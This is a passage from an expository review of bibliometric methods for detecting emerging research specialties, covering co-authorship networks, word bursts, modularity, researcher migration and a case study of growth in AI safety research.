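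Honorary authors, who contributed little or nothing to a paper, add links that no formula can identify. Newman describes a milder case in biomedicine, where a researcher may become a co-author by supplying a chemical for an experiment. Someone who supplies several unrelated laboratories would have high betweenness and look like the founder of an interdisciplinary specialty.

Names shared by several people create the same kind of false bridge. In the biomedical data, "T. Suzuki" had published 1,697 papers in five years, nearly one a day. Newman therefore built each network twice, once with surnames and all initials, which tends to split one person into several, and once with surnames and first initials only, which tends to merge different people. With first initials only, the number of biomedical authors fell from 1.52 million to 1.09 million, but the giant component's share barely changed,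 rising from 92.6 to 93.5 per cent. Naming errors thus have fairly little effect on that share, but they can distort betweenness more, because one merged name can join two separate groups.

Modern databases give authors identification numbers, which help distinguish them but still contain mistakes. In *Beyond coauthorship*, a study of 120,323 transportation papers, Choi (2026) found that one researcher, Lijun Sun, had been split into five author records, and left another 150 suspected splits unresolved.

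### When co-authorship and citation disagree

Evidence from co-authorship and co-citation networks sometimes agrees. In string theory, collaboration became more connected after a theoretical breakthrough in 1984. Nakajima and colleagues found that the modularity of the field's co-citation network fell at about the same time, as researchers drew on a more unified literature.

Rival laboratories and people who work alone normally cite each other often but write few papers together. Researchers with this pattern may form a specialty, or they may be as separate as the physicists and social network analysts who studied small worlds. Co-authorship data cannot distinguish the two cases, because rivals and strangers both have few co-authorship links. Interviews or records of who attends whose conferences could distinguish them.

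Researchers who write papers together but cite different literature are usually connected by an employer, an instrument or a technique. For example, a statistician who analyses data for a cancer group and a heart group links the two in the co-authorship network, although neither group has any reason to read the other's work. Community detection may then place researchers from one university hospital in a single cluster, which an analyst could mistake for a specialty.

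Timing can also explain the disagreement. Choi divided transportation researchers into 172 communities by co-authorship and 23 by the similarity of their papers' text. The match between the two divisions was 0.23 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), though the unequal numbers of groups would have kept it below 1. Choi then looked at pairs of researchers whose work was very similar but who were at least three links apart in the co-authorship network in 2019. By 2025 these pairs had become co-authors 16 to 33 times as often as pairs in the comparison groups, one of which consisted of people who published in the same journals. Similar work can therefore precede collaboration, and an analyst who waits for a giant component may recognise a new specialty years late. But two researchers picked at random almost never write together, so even at 33 times that rate, most of the similar pairs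 could still have no joint paper.

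## Signs that a new specialty is emerging

A giant component may appear only years after a specialty has formed, so analysts look for earlier signs. They call all of these signs "emergence", a word that covers at least four different events.

| Event | What the analyst measures | How it can happen without a new specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Words, methods or combinations of references that did not occur before | Nobody takes up the new idea |
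| Fast growth | Papers, authors or citations per year | An old field gets more money or a fashionable name |
| A new cluster | A group of papers or cited works with no counterpart the year before | A few works just pass a citation threshold |
| The joining of literatures | Co-citations between groups of works that authors used to cite separately | One long review cites all of them |

In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) drew five criteria for emerging technologies from 12 earlier studies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity about what will come of the technology. The 12 studies agreed on little. Nine mentioned impact, but only two mentioned novelty. A 2018 adaptation of the criteria to research topics replaced prominent impact with scientific impact, according to *Detecting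 Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022).

Coherence is the criterion that comes closest to describing a specialty, because it requires a community of experts that has separated to some degree from its parent fields. Rotolo and colleagues suggest looking for a decline in the number of competing terms, a settled acronym, and new conference sessions and journals.

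A case can meet some criteria and fail others. Cold fusion was radically novel, promised an enormous impact and was highly uncertain, but it fails on coherence because its co-authorship network never became connected. Research on the 2009 swine flu pandemic grew fast and mattered a great deal, but it fails on novelty because influenza was an old subject. In nanotechnology, coherence is in dispute. Rotolo and colleagues point out that a government has to believe nanotechnology is a single field before funding it, which gives researchers a reason to claim more unity than their work has.

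The criteria also peak at different times. At the start, novelty and uncertainty are high while growth, coherence and impact are low. By the time a community has formed and the number of papers is growing, novelty is declining. A detector that required high scores on all five at once would therefore miss most cases.

### Bursts of words

Jon Kleinberg's burst model of 2002 looks for periods when a word appears unusually often. It treats the stream of papers as the output of an imaginary machine that switches between a normal state and busier ones. Entering a busier state has a cost, which the analyst sets so that one slightly unusual year does not count as a burst. In a version with two states, a year in which $r$ of $d$ papers contain the word favours the busy state by

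$$r \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (d - r)\ln\frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the word's normal share of papers and $p_1$ is its share in the busy state. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and the word normally appears in 1 per cent of them and in 2 per cent during a burst. A year with 18 such papers scores 2.5. If entering the busy state costs 3, one such year is not a burst, but two in a row score 5.0 and are. A single year with 20 papers scores 3.9, which is enough by itself.

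The model separates a sustained rise from a chance fluctuation, but it does not show whether new people have taken up a problem or the same people have renamed it.

Chaomei Chen's program CiteSpace, in its 2006 version, combines bursts with co-citation. It draws a network of bursting terms and cited works, linking terms that occur together and works that are cited together. It also links each term to the works cited by papers that use it, so the analyst can see which older literature a newly popular term draws on. A burst is better evidence of a new line of research if the term also connects two clusters that previously had little to do with each other. Chen tried the program on research into mass extinctions and research into terrorism, and asked the scientists who wrote the pivotal papers to check the results. They knew their fields well but were not neutral judges, because the program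 had identified their own papers as turning points.

Simple growth measures remain common. Hladchenko (2026), in *Emerging and established topics in drone research*, used BERTopic to sort 65,036 articles from 2020 to 2025 into 468 topics, though the program left 47 per cent of the articles without a topic. Hladchenko counted a topic as a "weak signal" of something emerging if its share of the articles was below average but growing. About a third of the topics (154) qualified, but because any growth above zero was enough, some may have done so by chance.

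### New clusters

Looking for clusters that did not exist the year before produces too many candidates for new specialties. In Small's 1976 comparison of two years, more than a third of the clusters were entirely new. In *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology* (2014), Small, Boyack and Klavans therefore required two maps of the literature to agree.

*Validating emerging topics in science and technology*, a 2013 talk, describes the procedure and the checks on it. One map used direct citation to sort 18 million documents from 1996 to 2010 into more than 84,000 clusters. Most of these clusters lasted all fifteen years, so the appearance of a new cluster was a strong sign of something new. The other map used co-citation to form clusters separately for each year, then linked similar clusters from year to year into threads, most of which were short. Each direct citation cluster's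 score was the number of its papers in threads that had just begun, minus a deduction designed to reward growth. In the talk's example, 58 of a cluster's 64 papers were in new threads. Subtracting 3, presumably the number of papers from the year before, gave a score of 55.

Small and colleagues took the 25 highest-scoring clusters for each year from 2007 to 2010. Some appeared more than once, which left 71 topics. They included iron-based superconductors, cell reprogramming, swine flu and cloud computing. On average, a topic first scored as emerging 2.3 years after its most cited paper or the outside event that triggered it, so people working on it would usually have known about it already.

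One of the 71 topics, the safety of terpene alcohols as fragrance ingredients, came from a single issue of a journal. Both maps are built from the same citations, so a batch of papers that appear together and cite the same works will look new and fast-growing on both, and both maps can be wrong for the same reason.

No accepted list of emerging topics exists to check the ranking against, so Small and colleagues used scientific prizes instead. Five of 11 winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences, then new, had published in a top-25 cluster, compared with 4 of 51 winners of the older Lasker awards. Recent prizewinners were also better represented in emerging topics than similar authors with comparable citations, but Small and colleagues judged the evidence neither conclusive nor statistically significant. They did not look for emerging topics that their ranking had missed. Prizes are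 also awarded for important discoveries, which can be absorbed into an existing specialty without creating a new one.

### Before a topic has a name

Bursts and new clusters appear only once papers on the new subject exist. In *How Are Topics Born?*, Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017) looked for an earlier phase, when researchers from several areas are converging on a problem that nobody has named yet. They expected links between existing topics to strengthen during this phase.

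Salatino and colleagues used the keywords of three million papers to compare 75 computer science topics whose names first appeared between 2000 and 2010 with 100 established ones. For each new topic, they took the existing topics that it later appeared with most often and examined the links between them in the five years before the new topic appeared. To measure the strength of a link between two topics, they calculated the share of each topic's papers that also concerned the other, then took the harmonic mean of the two shares, which leans towards the smaller one. If topic A has 200 papers, topic B has 100, and 20 papers concern both, the shares are 10 and 20 per cent and the strength is 13 per cent. They averaged these strengths over every triangle of three linked topics and calculated how fast the average rose.

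Links between topics strengthened faster before a new topic appeared than they did around established topics. For example, research on the World Wide Web was drawing closer to information retrieval and artificial intelligence before the semantic web got its name in 2001. But the strength of the statistical evidence varied oddly with the number of neighbouring topics included. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.04 with 20 neighbours, 0.07 with 40 and about 10⁻⁴⁵ with 60. A second measure, based on how many new triangles of linked topics formed, was more consistent and clearly distinguished new topics from established ones at all three settings.

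Salatino and colleagues also reported that a simple threshold could identify new topics without false positives. In 2004, a threshold of 0.41 selected 8 of the 9 new topics and none of the 9 established ones. But they chose a different threshold for each year after seeing the scores, including 0.35 for 2001 and 0.23 for 2006, so an analyst working in 2004 would not have known which to use. Applied to the 2004 scores, the 2001 threshold would have selected 3 established topics along with the 8 new ones, and the 2006 threshold would have selected all 18 topics.

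A more basic problem is that the neighbours of a new topic are known only after it has appeared. Salatino and colleagues acknowledged that this prevented their selection from being used in an automatic detector. In his doctoral thesis, *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), Salatino instead searched the whole network for clusters of topics whose links were strengthening. He then checked whether these clusters matched the neighbours of 1,408 topics that later appeared.

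Standard community detection did badly at this. One algorithm that maximises modularity put 7,866 topics for 2008 into a single cluster. Its precision stayed below 40 per cent however loosely Salatino defined a match, so most of its clusters matched no new topic. His own algorithm, which lets a topic belong to several clusters, produced clusters of about 20 topics. It did better, but only when he defined a match loosely, so that a cluster and a new topic's neighbours needed only a few topics in common.

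### Literatures that join up

If the links between topics grow stronger, separate areas may be coming together. Nakajima and colleagues looked for the same process in the intellectual base, the older works that papers cite. If papers start citing older works from separate groups together, the modularity of the co-citation network should fall.

In the six-paper example, the groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} have a modularity of 0.395. Suppose two more papers appear, one citing c and d and the other citing b and e. The total link weight rises from 10 to 12, and both additions run between the groups. Modularity falls to

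$$\frac{9}{12} - \left(\frac{13}{24}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{11}{24}\right)^2 = 0.247$$

Nakajima and colleagues followed three fields through overlapping three-year windows. A single modularity value for each window could depend heavily on a few papers, so they resampled each window 1,000 times. Each resample contained as many papers as the original window, drawn at random with replacement, which left out about 37 per cent of the papers on average. For every resample, they built the co-citation network, found communities with a stochastic block model and calculated modularity. They then paired every value from one window with every value from the next, and called a fall in modularity large if the later value was lower in roughly three-quarters of the pairs.

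| | Higher-order network science | Superstring theory | Graph representation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 16,530 | 24,275 | 45,433 |
| Period | 2000–2024 | 1975–2005 | 2005–2024 |
| Window examined for key papers | 2018–2020 | 1983–1985 | 2015–2017 |
| Modularity in the previous window | 0.744 | 0.417 | 0.586 |
| Modularity in this window | 0.658 | 0.330 | 0.556 |
| Share of the fall that remains without the key paper | 21% | 53% | 80% |

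The fall in modularity in superstring theory coincided with the breakthrough of 1984, which historians of physics had independently documented. In graph representation learning, which applies machine learning to networks, modularity fell in every window ending from 2017 to 2021, as work on neural networks brought together several older methods. It then rose again, which Nakajima and colleagues interpret as the field dividing into new branches.

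For higher-order network science, they also compared the period before 2020 with the years from 2020 on, keeping only pairs of works that at least three papers had cited together. Modularity fell from 0.820 to 0.549, and the share of co-citations that crossed between academic fields rose from 30.9 to 37.3 per cent. Physics, neuroscience and the social sciences became more prominent in a literature that mathematics and computer science had dominated. Network growth cannot explain the drop in modularity. Larger networks in their data tended to have lower modularity, but this one shrank from 5,474 works to 4,469.

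The size of the drop depends on how many papers must cite a pair together.

| Minimum number of papers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity before 2020 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Modularity from 2020 on | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At a minimum of nine, modularity rises slightly, but the earlier network then has only 83 works. The earlier period is twenty years long and the later one five. Authors writing two decades apart tend to cite different works, which could by itself produce more separate groups in the earlier network. Comparing three-year windows avoids this problem and still shows a fall in modularity, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

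The choice of algorithm matters less. When Nakajima and colleagues replaced the stochastic block model with the Leiden algorithm, modularity fell at about the same times, although the fall in superstring theory came a year later and narrowly missed their threshold for a large fall. The number of communities was far less reliable. Repeated runs of the block model on the same network produced between 327 and 1,369 communities, while modularity barely changed.

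### One review article

The fall in higher-order network science around 2020 came largely from one paper, a review by Federico Battiston and colleagues that brought together work from physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience. In resamples without the review, only about a fifth of the fall remained.

One long reference list is enough to do this. In the original six-paper example, a single review citing all six works would add 15 links, 9 of them between the two groups. Modularity would fall from 0.395 to 0.099, a much larger drop than the two ordinary papers caused.

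Requiring at least three papers to cite each pair reduces this effect. Under that rule, 85 per cent of the fall in higher-order network science remained when the review was removed, so other authors were also connecting the same groups. They may have been following the review, or the review may have appeared because the field was already coming together. Nakajima and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

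The key paper in a new specialty need not be famous. In superstring theory, it was a set of lecture notes by the physicist John Ellis, which had few citations but drew on several separate lines of work.

Language models make it easy to write reviews with long reference lists, and Nakajima and colleagues warn that such reviews could make literatures look connected when researchers have not brought them together. They did not measure the effect. Their rule of three papers would remove the links created by one machine-written review, but not those created by dozens of reviews that draw on the same sources. Leaving out all reviews would also remove papers like Battiston's, which many researchers in the field probably did read. It would be better to check whether ordinary research papers by unconnected authors also cite across the groups.

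### Recognising and predicting

Explaining a specialty's emergence once it is well known is much easier than predicting it. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings*, used new clusters of journals to detect the emergence of AIDS research and nanotechnology in the 1980s. But by the time a subject has several journals, its researchers almost certainly know that it exists.

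Nakajima and colleagues describe their method as retrospective. They acknowledge that choosing three fields already known to have emerged or changed is a form of confirmation. Their search terms also relied on hindsight. They based the query for higher-order network science on Battiston's 2020 review, which turned out to dominate the fall in modularity. An analyst in 2018 could not have used that review to decide which papers belonged to the field. They accept that a different query could change the results.

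Recent data is also incomplete. In the copy of the database used for the analysis, 48.7 per cent of the 2024 papers on higher-order network science and 40.8 per cent of those on graph representation learning had no recorded references. The data is therefore least reliable for the latest years, which matter most for prediction, and the recent rise in modularity in graph representation learning may partly reflect missing data.

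A fair test of prediction uses only data available when the prediction is made. Michels and Rettinger, in *Emerging topics in science*, trained a detector on data from 2000 and 2001 and evaluated it on 2002 to 2007. The detector was meant to shorten the list of candidates that people have to examine by hand. *The Emerging Clusters Model* (2015) takes a similar approach to patents, defining clusters as soon as a period ends and using no later information. Chen's structural variation analysis (2012) measures how far a new paper's references connect previously separate clusters. Chen found that one such measure predicted the paper's later citations better than the number of references it contained. However, predicting a paper's citations or finding a cluster of patents does not by itself show that a specialty is emerging.

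### False alarms

None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for detecting new specialties as they form. Measuring one would require following a full set of candidates, including those that never became specialties. Rotolo and colleagues complained in 2015 that studies of emergence seldom include cases that looked promising and then failed. The established topics in the 2017 study by Salatino and colleagues are not such cases, because they had already succeeded.

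The results of Nakajima and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often the method gives false alarms. They discuss twelve large falls in modularity across the three fields, eight of which came when they expected. They interpret the unexpected falls in 2014 and 2017 as early signs of change, and those in 1992 and 2022 as later reorganisation. The 1992 fall in superstring theory was more consistent across resamples than the fall at the time of the 1984 breakthrough. These interpretations may be right, but if every unexpected fall is explained in this way, no result can count against the method. If the four were false alarms, a third of the method's signals would be mistaken, even in fields selected because something had happened there.

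A fall in modularity can also be a sign of scientists reaching agreement on a disputed claim instead of a new field, which is how Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman interpreted it in 2010. Some new fields also grow without a fall in modularity. For example, the literature of computational social science became more fragmented as the field grew.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when new specialties are rare. Suppose a database has 1,000 candidate clusters, of which 10 will become specialties. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 will produce about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. A test on nine new topics and nine established ones would not reveal this problem, because established topics far outnumber new ones in a real database.

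## Measuring the movement of researchers between fields

The first members of a new specialty come from existing fields. If physicists, biologists and computer scientists all start publishing on the same problem and stay with it, that is better evidence of a new community than a sudden rise in the use of a word. Bibliometricians look for such moves by tracking individual researchers' publications over time, but the number they find depends heavily on what they count as a move.

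### What counts as a move

Migration, in the strict sense, means that a researcher who published mainly in one field now publishes mainly in another and stays there. It is seldom abrupt. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) draws on the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's observation that scientists usually work on several problems at once. They add a problem, replace one or drop one, and only many such steps together amount to a change of field.

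Several other events look like migration in a publication record. The table shows eight papers by one researcher in date order, with P for physics and C for computing. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the mix of fields in the first four papers and the mix in the last four (1 means the same mix, 0 means no fields in common).

| Event | Papers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | P P P P C C C C | 0 |
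| A single excursion | P P P C P P P P | 0.95 |
| A collaboration in which computer scientists bring in a physicist | P P P C P P P P | 0.95 |
| A permanent widening of interests | P P P P P C P C | 0.71 |
| The same work under a new label | P P P P C C C C | 0 |

An excursion into another field and a collaboration with its researchers leave the same sequence of papers, so the analyst has to look at the co-authors. A physicist whose only computing paper has four computer scientists on it probably supplied the physics. Either can also lead to a real move between fields. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, found that scholars with more previous collaborators were more likely to start on a new topic.

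Researchers who move to a new field also look like researchers who only relabel their existing work, and their co-authors don't help to distinguish the two. The analyst has to read the papers or apply one fixed classification to both periods. Labels can also stay the same while the work changes. Gautheron cites a complaint by the physicist Peter Woit, which Gautheron calls controversial, that string theorists have almost stopped doing string theory but still call themselves string theorists.

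Large numbers of researchers can make excursions into another field at the same time. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* assigns each author of a COVID-19 paper to the main topic of their career, and by July 2021 those topics included many that were remote from infectious disease. Counting everyone with a COVID-19 paper as a migrant would have shown one of the largest migrations in the history of science, but determining how many stayed requires years of later papers.

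### From a list of papers to a move

The first step is to identify which papers each person wrote. Mistakes here distort the results more than in most bibliometric work, because if a database merges a physicist and a computer scientist who share a name, the profile looks like one person who changed fields. Suppose that, of 1,000 profiles, 30 belong to researchers who changed fields and another 40 each combine two people. If half of those 40 combine people from different fields, 20 of the 50 recorded moves are false.

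Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, checked 100 author names by hand and found that the database had the right papers for 96 per cent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 4 per cent error rate is the same as in the invented example. They also looked only for merged profiles. A split profile has the opposite effect, because one person seems to leave the old field and an unrelated newcomer to enter the new one. The profiles of people who change fields may be especially likely to be split, since programs that match records often rely on similar subjects and shared co-authors, and both change when a researcher moves.

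Next, the analyst assigns a field to each paper, using a database's subject codes, the journal or the text. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) notes that *OpenAlex*, the free database that Lu and colleagues used, is still revising both its author profiles and its automatically assigned topics. The same analysis a year later could therefore find different moves between fields.

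The last step is to compare early work with late work. Suppose a researcher's early papers are 80 per cent physics and 20 per cent computing, and the late ones are 20 per cent physics and 80 per cent computing. The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.8^2}} = \frac{0.32}{0.68} = 0.47$$

Subtracting the cosine similarity of 0.47 from 1 gives a change of 0.53, about halfway along the scale. A main-field rule, which puts each researcher in the field where they have most papers, counts this as a complete move from physics to computing. It would also count a shift from 55 per cent physics to 45 per cent as a complete move, although the cosine similarity there is 0.98. It would show no move for someone who went from 90 per cent physics to 60 per cent, which is a much larger change.

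A finer classification counts more researchers as having changed fields. Suppose a researcher first publishes eight papers in particle physics and two in computing, and later publishes eight in condensed matter and two in computing. If physics is a single field, the cosine similarity between the early and late papers is 1. If particle physics and condensed matter are separate fields, it falls to 4 / 68 = 0.06. A statement that 30 per cent of researchers changed fields therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many fields the classification had.

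### Physicists who change topic

The best-known studies are of physicists because the journals of the American Physical Society long used a detailed subject code. In *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017) studied 14,715 physicists who had published at least 16 papers in those journals between 1976 and 2009. They measured the change in each physicist's interests as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the first eight papers and the last eight across 67 topics.

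Most physicists' subjects changed little between their first and last eight papers, and the number of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change grew. When Jia and colleagues replaced the subjects in each person's record with random ones, most of the resulting careers showed a large change, which suggests that real physicists tend to move to subjects close to those they already know. The results were similar with six or ten papers at each end of the career, and with 16 consecutive papers instead of the first and last eight.

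Aleta and colleagues (2019), in *Explore with caution*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using data from the same publisher. According to Gautheron's summary, they followed 103,246 physicists over 26 years and found that most had gradually moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area. The two studies covered different people and measured change differently, so both may be right about what they measured, but neither supports a simple statement about how often physicists move.

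Jia and colleagues also write that a radical shift, such as one from chemical biology to high-energy physics, is extremely unlikely. That may be true, but data from one society's physics journals could hardly establish it, because a physicist who left for biology would stop appearing in those journals.

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) identified researchers' topics without using subject codes. For each of 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers, they linked the physicist's papers by bibliographic coupling and used community detection to group the papers into topics. A typical physicist had about four topics of more than two papers each. For half of the physicists, the three largest topics contained over 70 per cent of their papers.

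Zeng and colleagues then calculated the switching probability, the chance that a researcher's next paper is on a different topic from the last. It peaked around the twentieth year of a career. The most productive physicists switched less than average for roughly the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. Those with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Researchers who started their careers in the 1970s worked on about as many topics as those who started in the 1950s, but switched between them more often.

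Switching probability measures how often a researcher changes topic between consecutive papers, not whether they have migrated. A physicist whose six papers alternate between topics A and B switches at all five opportunities but never leaves either topic. One who writes three papers on A and then three on B has moved, but switches at only one of the five opportunities. The rise that Zeng and colleagues found is therefore mostly an increase in working on several topics at once. Their method also defines topics separately within each researcher's papers, so it doesn't show which fields gained or lost researchers.

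Gautheron's study measured how 2,094 high-energy physicists shifted their attention between research areas, comparing the papers they published in 2000–2009 with those they published in 2015–2019, a period in which particle accelerators found no new physics beyond the established theory and astrophysical experiments became more attractive. Gautheron used a topic model on 186,162 abstracts to measure how each physicist divided their attention. Physicists in most research areas kept most of their attention there, but the share going to dark matter doubled. That attention came largely from work on neutrinos and on the electroweak sector, which includes the Higgs boson.

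The shifts were close to those that would require the least new learning, given what each physicist already knew. Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed more, and those with larger networks changed less. Gautheron chose 20 topics partly because 20 were just enough to reveal the changes he wanted to study. This choice is reasonable, but it means the study cannot show that 20 topics is the scale on which physicists move. He also trained models with 15 and 25 topics as a check.

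Even as dark matter research grew, its researchers communicated very little with the physicists who explain the same astronomical anomalies by modifying the theory of gravity. Gautheron suggests that particle physicists moved into dark matter research because they could use their existing knowledge there, whereas they could have used little of it in work on modified gravity.

### The pivot penalty

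Papers that depart further from their author's earlier work tend to be cited less. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this departure for millions of papers by comparing the journals each paper cites with those its author's earlier papers cited, on a scale from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. Of the papers with the smallest departures, 7.4 per cent were among the top 5 per cent by citations, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. This citation penalty had grown over five decades and also appeared in patents.

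Part of the pivot penalty could be selection, since researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else and might have done poorly in any field. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied outside events, including the pandemic, that pushed or pulled people into new areas, and still found a penalty. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version, praises the data but objects to the use of journals instead of fields, and suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The objection about journals matters for measuring migration because someone who takes up a new problem in the same journals scores near 0, while someone who brings an old method to a new audience may score near 1.

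The penalty also applies to individual papers, so it covers excursions as well as permanent moves. It does not describe a newcomer's tenth paper in the new field.

### People who leave no papers

These studies all leave out most researchers. Zeng and colleagues started with 236,884 people, but their main sample was 3,420, or 1.4 per cent. They got similar results for 15,373 people with at least 20 papers. Gautheron required five papers in each period, and acknowledges that this excludes everyone who left high-energy physics. The median physicist in his sample had been publishing for 23 years by 2015. The studies show how successful people change topic while staying in a field, but they can't show how many tried to enter a field and failed.

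Bibliometric databases don't record attempts to change fields that fail before the researcher publishes in the new field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to PhD programmes were less likely to be admitted if they came from another discipline. The average penalty was 1.09 percentage points when any change of specialty counted as a move, 0.87 when distance was based on how often people from one field apply to the other, and 0.80 when it was based on the language of the two fields. The similarity of these estimates suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on how a move is defined.

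Newcomers who publish in a field often do not publish in it again. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Those whose first paper had an established computer scientist as a co-author were 1.37 times as likely to publish in the field again within three years as those on teams made up only of newcomers. The difference was 19.2 percentage points, which implies rates of about 71 and 52 per cent. The co-author may have helped them stay, or established researchers may pick newcomers who would have stayed anyway. In either case, counting arrivals without checking whether they publish again within three years will overstate a field's new membership, and the error will be larger for a field whose newcomers mostly work with each other.

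### Inflow as evidence of a new specialty

The argument from inflow is that researchers give up citations and years of accumulated skill when they move, so if many of them move to the same area, something there must be worth the loss. If they then stay and cite each other, a specialty may be forming. But a count of arrivals can rise for other reasons.

A topic can gain researchers simply because its whole field is growing. Li and colleagues compared the authors who posted computer science papers on arXiv, the main preprint server, in 2021 and 2025. Between those years 240,502 people arrived or returned and 87,539 dropped out, so the number of authors nearly doubled. In a field growing that fast, almost any topic will show a large inflow. Roughly three-quarters of those who first posted there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, but the largest group of these had published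 in computer science and were new only to the server. Among those who had published only in other fields, nearly three-quarters came from engineering or from the life sciences and medicine.

A map of movement between topics can gain links simply because the topics have more authors, even if each author is no more likely to switch. *Quantifying the diaspora of knowledge in the last century* links two topics if at least one author switched from one to the other within five years, and shows far more links in 2010 than in 1910. If each author has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular switch, a topic with 100 authors has about a 10 per cent chance of a link, and a topic with 5,000 authors has a 99 per cent chance.

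Counts based on main fields can also mistake work in two fields for movement between them. Lu and colleagues labelled 3.7 million computer scientists as AI, systems or theory for each year in which they published, according to which field had most of their papers. They counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81 per cent (about 494,000) ended in AI. But someone who alternates between an AI paper one year and a systems paper the next changes label every year without leaving either field. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) likewise finds especially frequent moves in both directions between computer vision and AI, as one would expect if many people work on both.

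Even if all the other 424,000 changes were people leaving AI, changes into AI would still outnumber changes out of it by about 70,000. There was therefore a net movement towards AI, but it could be as small as a seventh of the headline number. Lu and colleagues' separate yearly inflow rate cannot show how large the net movement was, because it counts new authors along with people who switched.

They also describe the people who moved into AI as mid-career, with the probability of a move highest at an age of 31.8. But they measure age as the number of years since a person's first publication, so the peak would come nearer the end of a typical career than the middle.

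Relabelling is harder to rule out than general growth, as in the case of AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The total grew from 6,946 papers a year to 20,160, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to 1,290. If safety had only kept its share, there would have been about 100 in 2025, so general growth explains very little of the rise.

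Some of the rest may come from the definitions, which Silva describes as the study's main design decision. Research on interpreting "highly capable systems" is classed as safety, while research on explaining narrow or deployed models is classed as reliability. A researcher who explained the decisions of small image classifiers in 2020 and uses similar methods on large language models in 2025 could change class without changing much else. Whether that person has joined a new specialty depends on whom they now work with and cite, which the classification does not record.

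ETO, a project that tracks research worldwide, gives a different picture of growth. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the number of AI safety papers grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research, because AI research was growing too. The conferences Silva studied are a small and selective part of that literature, and the two projects define safety differently.

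### Moves into AI safety

No study seems to have measured how many researchers have moved into AI safety from other disciplines. Of those that come closest, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts authors by how many safety and ethics papers they have written, not by what they worked on before. *What holds AI safety together?* identifies many researchers who moved mid-career between kinds of institution rather than disciplines.

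Surveys of people's backgrounds are informal. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles to track where more than 600 alumni of research fellowships, perhaps a third to a half of the total, went afterwards. *How to become an AI safety researcher* lists the degrees of the researchers interviewed for it, and warns that the sample was not random and included only people who had succeeded. In *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety*, Sam and Jan look at how well neuroscience and cognitive science are represented, and admit to a bias in favour of their own background. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Many people in such jobs never write a research paper, so a bibliometric study would miss them even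 if their move succeeded.

Publication records also don't show when a researcher changed discipline before first publishing, as with someone who studied physics and then published only on AI safety. Others add AI safety to their existing work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) was written by academics in computer and information science, three of whom also engage with technical AI safety. A rule based on each researcher's main field might never count those three as having entered AI safety.

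The data needed to measure movement into AI safety properly already exist. An analyst could take everyone whose first AI safety paper appeared in a given year, look up their earlier papers, and classify those papers by a scheme fixed in advance. Suppose there were 1,000 such people, of whom 600 had no earlier papers, 330 had published mainly in machine learning and 70 mainly in other disciplines. People from other disciplines would make up 7 per cent of all newcomers, or 17.5 per cent of the 400 with earlier papers. To interpret either figure, the analyst would need to repeat the measurement for another fast-growing topic in machine learning and check how many of the 70 were still publishing on safety three years later.

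## Whether a cluster is a specialty

A cluster consists of papers, and a specialty consists of people. Getting from one to the other takes an argument that bibliometricians seldom write out in full:

1. Authors cite the works that they use.
2. Authors who use the same works are working on the same problems.
3. People who work on the same problems form a group and recognise each other as colleagues.
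4. A clustering algorithm recovers that group.
5. The scale that the analyst chose is the scale of the specialty.

The argument for a cluster of similar texts is the same, with shared wording in place of shared citations. All five steps have to hold. If each step held for nine clusters in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about six in ten.

### From citations to shared problems

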